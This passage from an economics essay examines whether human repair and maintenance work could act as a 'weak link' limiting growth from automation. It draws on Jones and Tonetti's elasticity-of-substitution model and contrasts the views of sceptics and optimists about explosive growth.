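where *Y* is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of task *i*, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Such a task is a "weak link", and improving all the others without limit would still leave output finite.

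Suppose repair were the only task left to people. If it accounts for a share *r* of costs today and every other task became infinitely productive, total output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti mainly use a σ of 0.3. At that value, output could rise at most 3.6-fold if repair accounted for 5 percent of costs, and 7.2-fold if it accounted for 1 percent. With a σ of 0.5, the limits would be 20-fold and 100-fold. These cost shares are illustrative, but the limits depend heavily on σ. The limits also assume a fixed amount of repair. Ten times as many equally good repairers would raise each limit tenfold.

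The ceiling *L/h* corresponds to a σ of zero, where nothing can substitute for missing repair hours. In practice, owners can scrap broken machines, keep spare machines running or buy sturdier designs, so σ for repair is presumably above zero. No study appears to have measured it.

In this model, an economy that let repair fall behind would lose much of its potential output. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a result from the paper in which tasks worth 1 percent of the economy become ten times less productive, and output falls by 68 percent when σ is 0.2. With a σ of 0.3, it would fall by 39 percent. If repair were that 1 percent and stood still while everything else grew tenfold, output would grow only about three- to sixfold.

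#### How long a weak link takes to matter

Jones and Tonetti also run two simulations of future growth. In the slower one, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in US private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the faster one, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth ultimately falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

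In the slower version, the permanent human tasks have almost no visible effect for about 75 years. Similarly, the technicians in the repair calculation don't limit the growth of the robot workforce until nearly all the technicians are busy. Fast early growth would therefore not show that repair had stopped being a problem.

The historical part of the paper supports the general idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no further tasks but kept improving the machines they already used. A lower σ of 0.1 reduces the estimate to 57 percent. Both figures rest on unusual data, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over.

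However, their evidence does not show that repair is a permanent weak link. They assumed that 3 percent of tasks are never automated in order to illustrate what would happen, and did not estimate that share from data.

### Where sceptics and optimists disagree

Sceptics of explosive growth seldom mention maintenance by name. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, although they expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly. Their argument is about how economies grow in general. Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to do for decades, and one of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is somewhat closer to repair. Jesh Ramesh, a former maintenance manager, argues explicitly that technicians limit automated production,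 but he is writing about today's American factories.

The two sides' disagreement is clearest in their estimates of what AI could do before robots are ready. Jones and Tonetti find that if cognitive work making up a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by only 18 percent when σ is 0.3. Forethought expects AI direction of human workers to raise physical output about tenfold. Jones and Tonetti hold all other work constant, so their estimate excludes office workers moving into workshops and mechanics getting better at their jobs. Forethought's whole gain comes from changes of that kind. For repair, the disagreement is about how much faster technicians could work with very good advice and how many people could become technicians. Trials on real machines could measure the increase in speed fairly cheaply.

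Optimists can reply that a weak link stops growth only if it is permanent, and repair may just be the last job to be automated. The essay *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. The repair calculation gives this reply some support. At 200 hours per machine, 6.1 million technicians would be enough for almost eight years, or about 11 if AI direction made them ten times as productive. Robots would have those 11 years to learn the remaining repairs, with tens of millions of similar machines to practise on and owners willing to pay a great deal for a solution. If the stock of robots grew more slowly, they would have longer.

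Forecasts of economic growth are also a poor guide to the number of robots. The number of robots in US factories could double five times, from 393,000 to about 12.6 million, and robots could still be a small part of the economy. A sceptic about economic growth could therefore be right about the next 15 years even if the number of robots were growing quickly.

The sceptics' best answer is that robots would have to repair far more than other robots. The mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them need repair too. Much of that equipment is old or one of a kind, and owners cannot throw it away. Repairing millions of identical robot arms would do little to prepare a robot for a flooded mine or a 50-year-old turbine. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after the "vast majority" of weak links have been automated. Optimists would have to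 assume that robots can learn to repair old and unusual equipment too, or that the new economy can replace it with designs that robots can maintain before the technicians run out.
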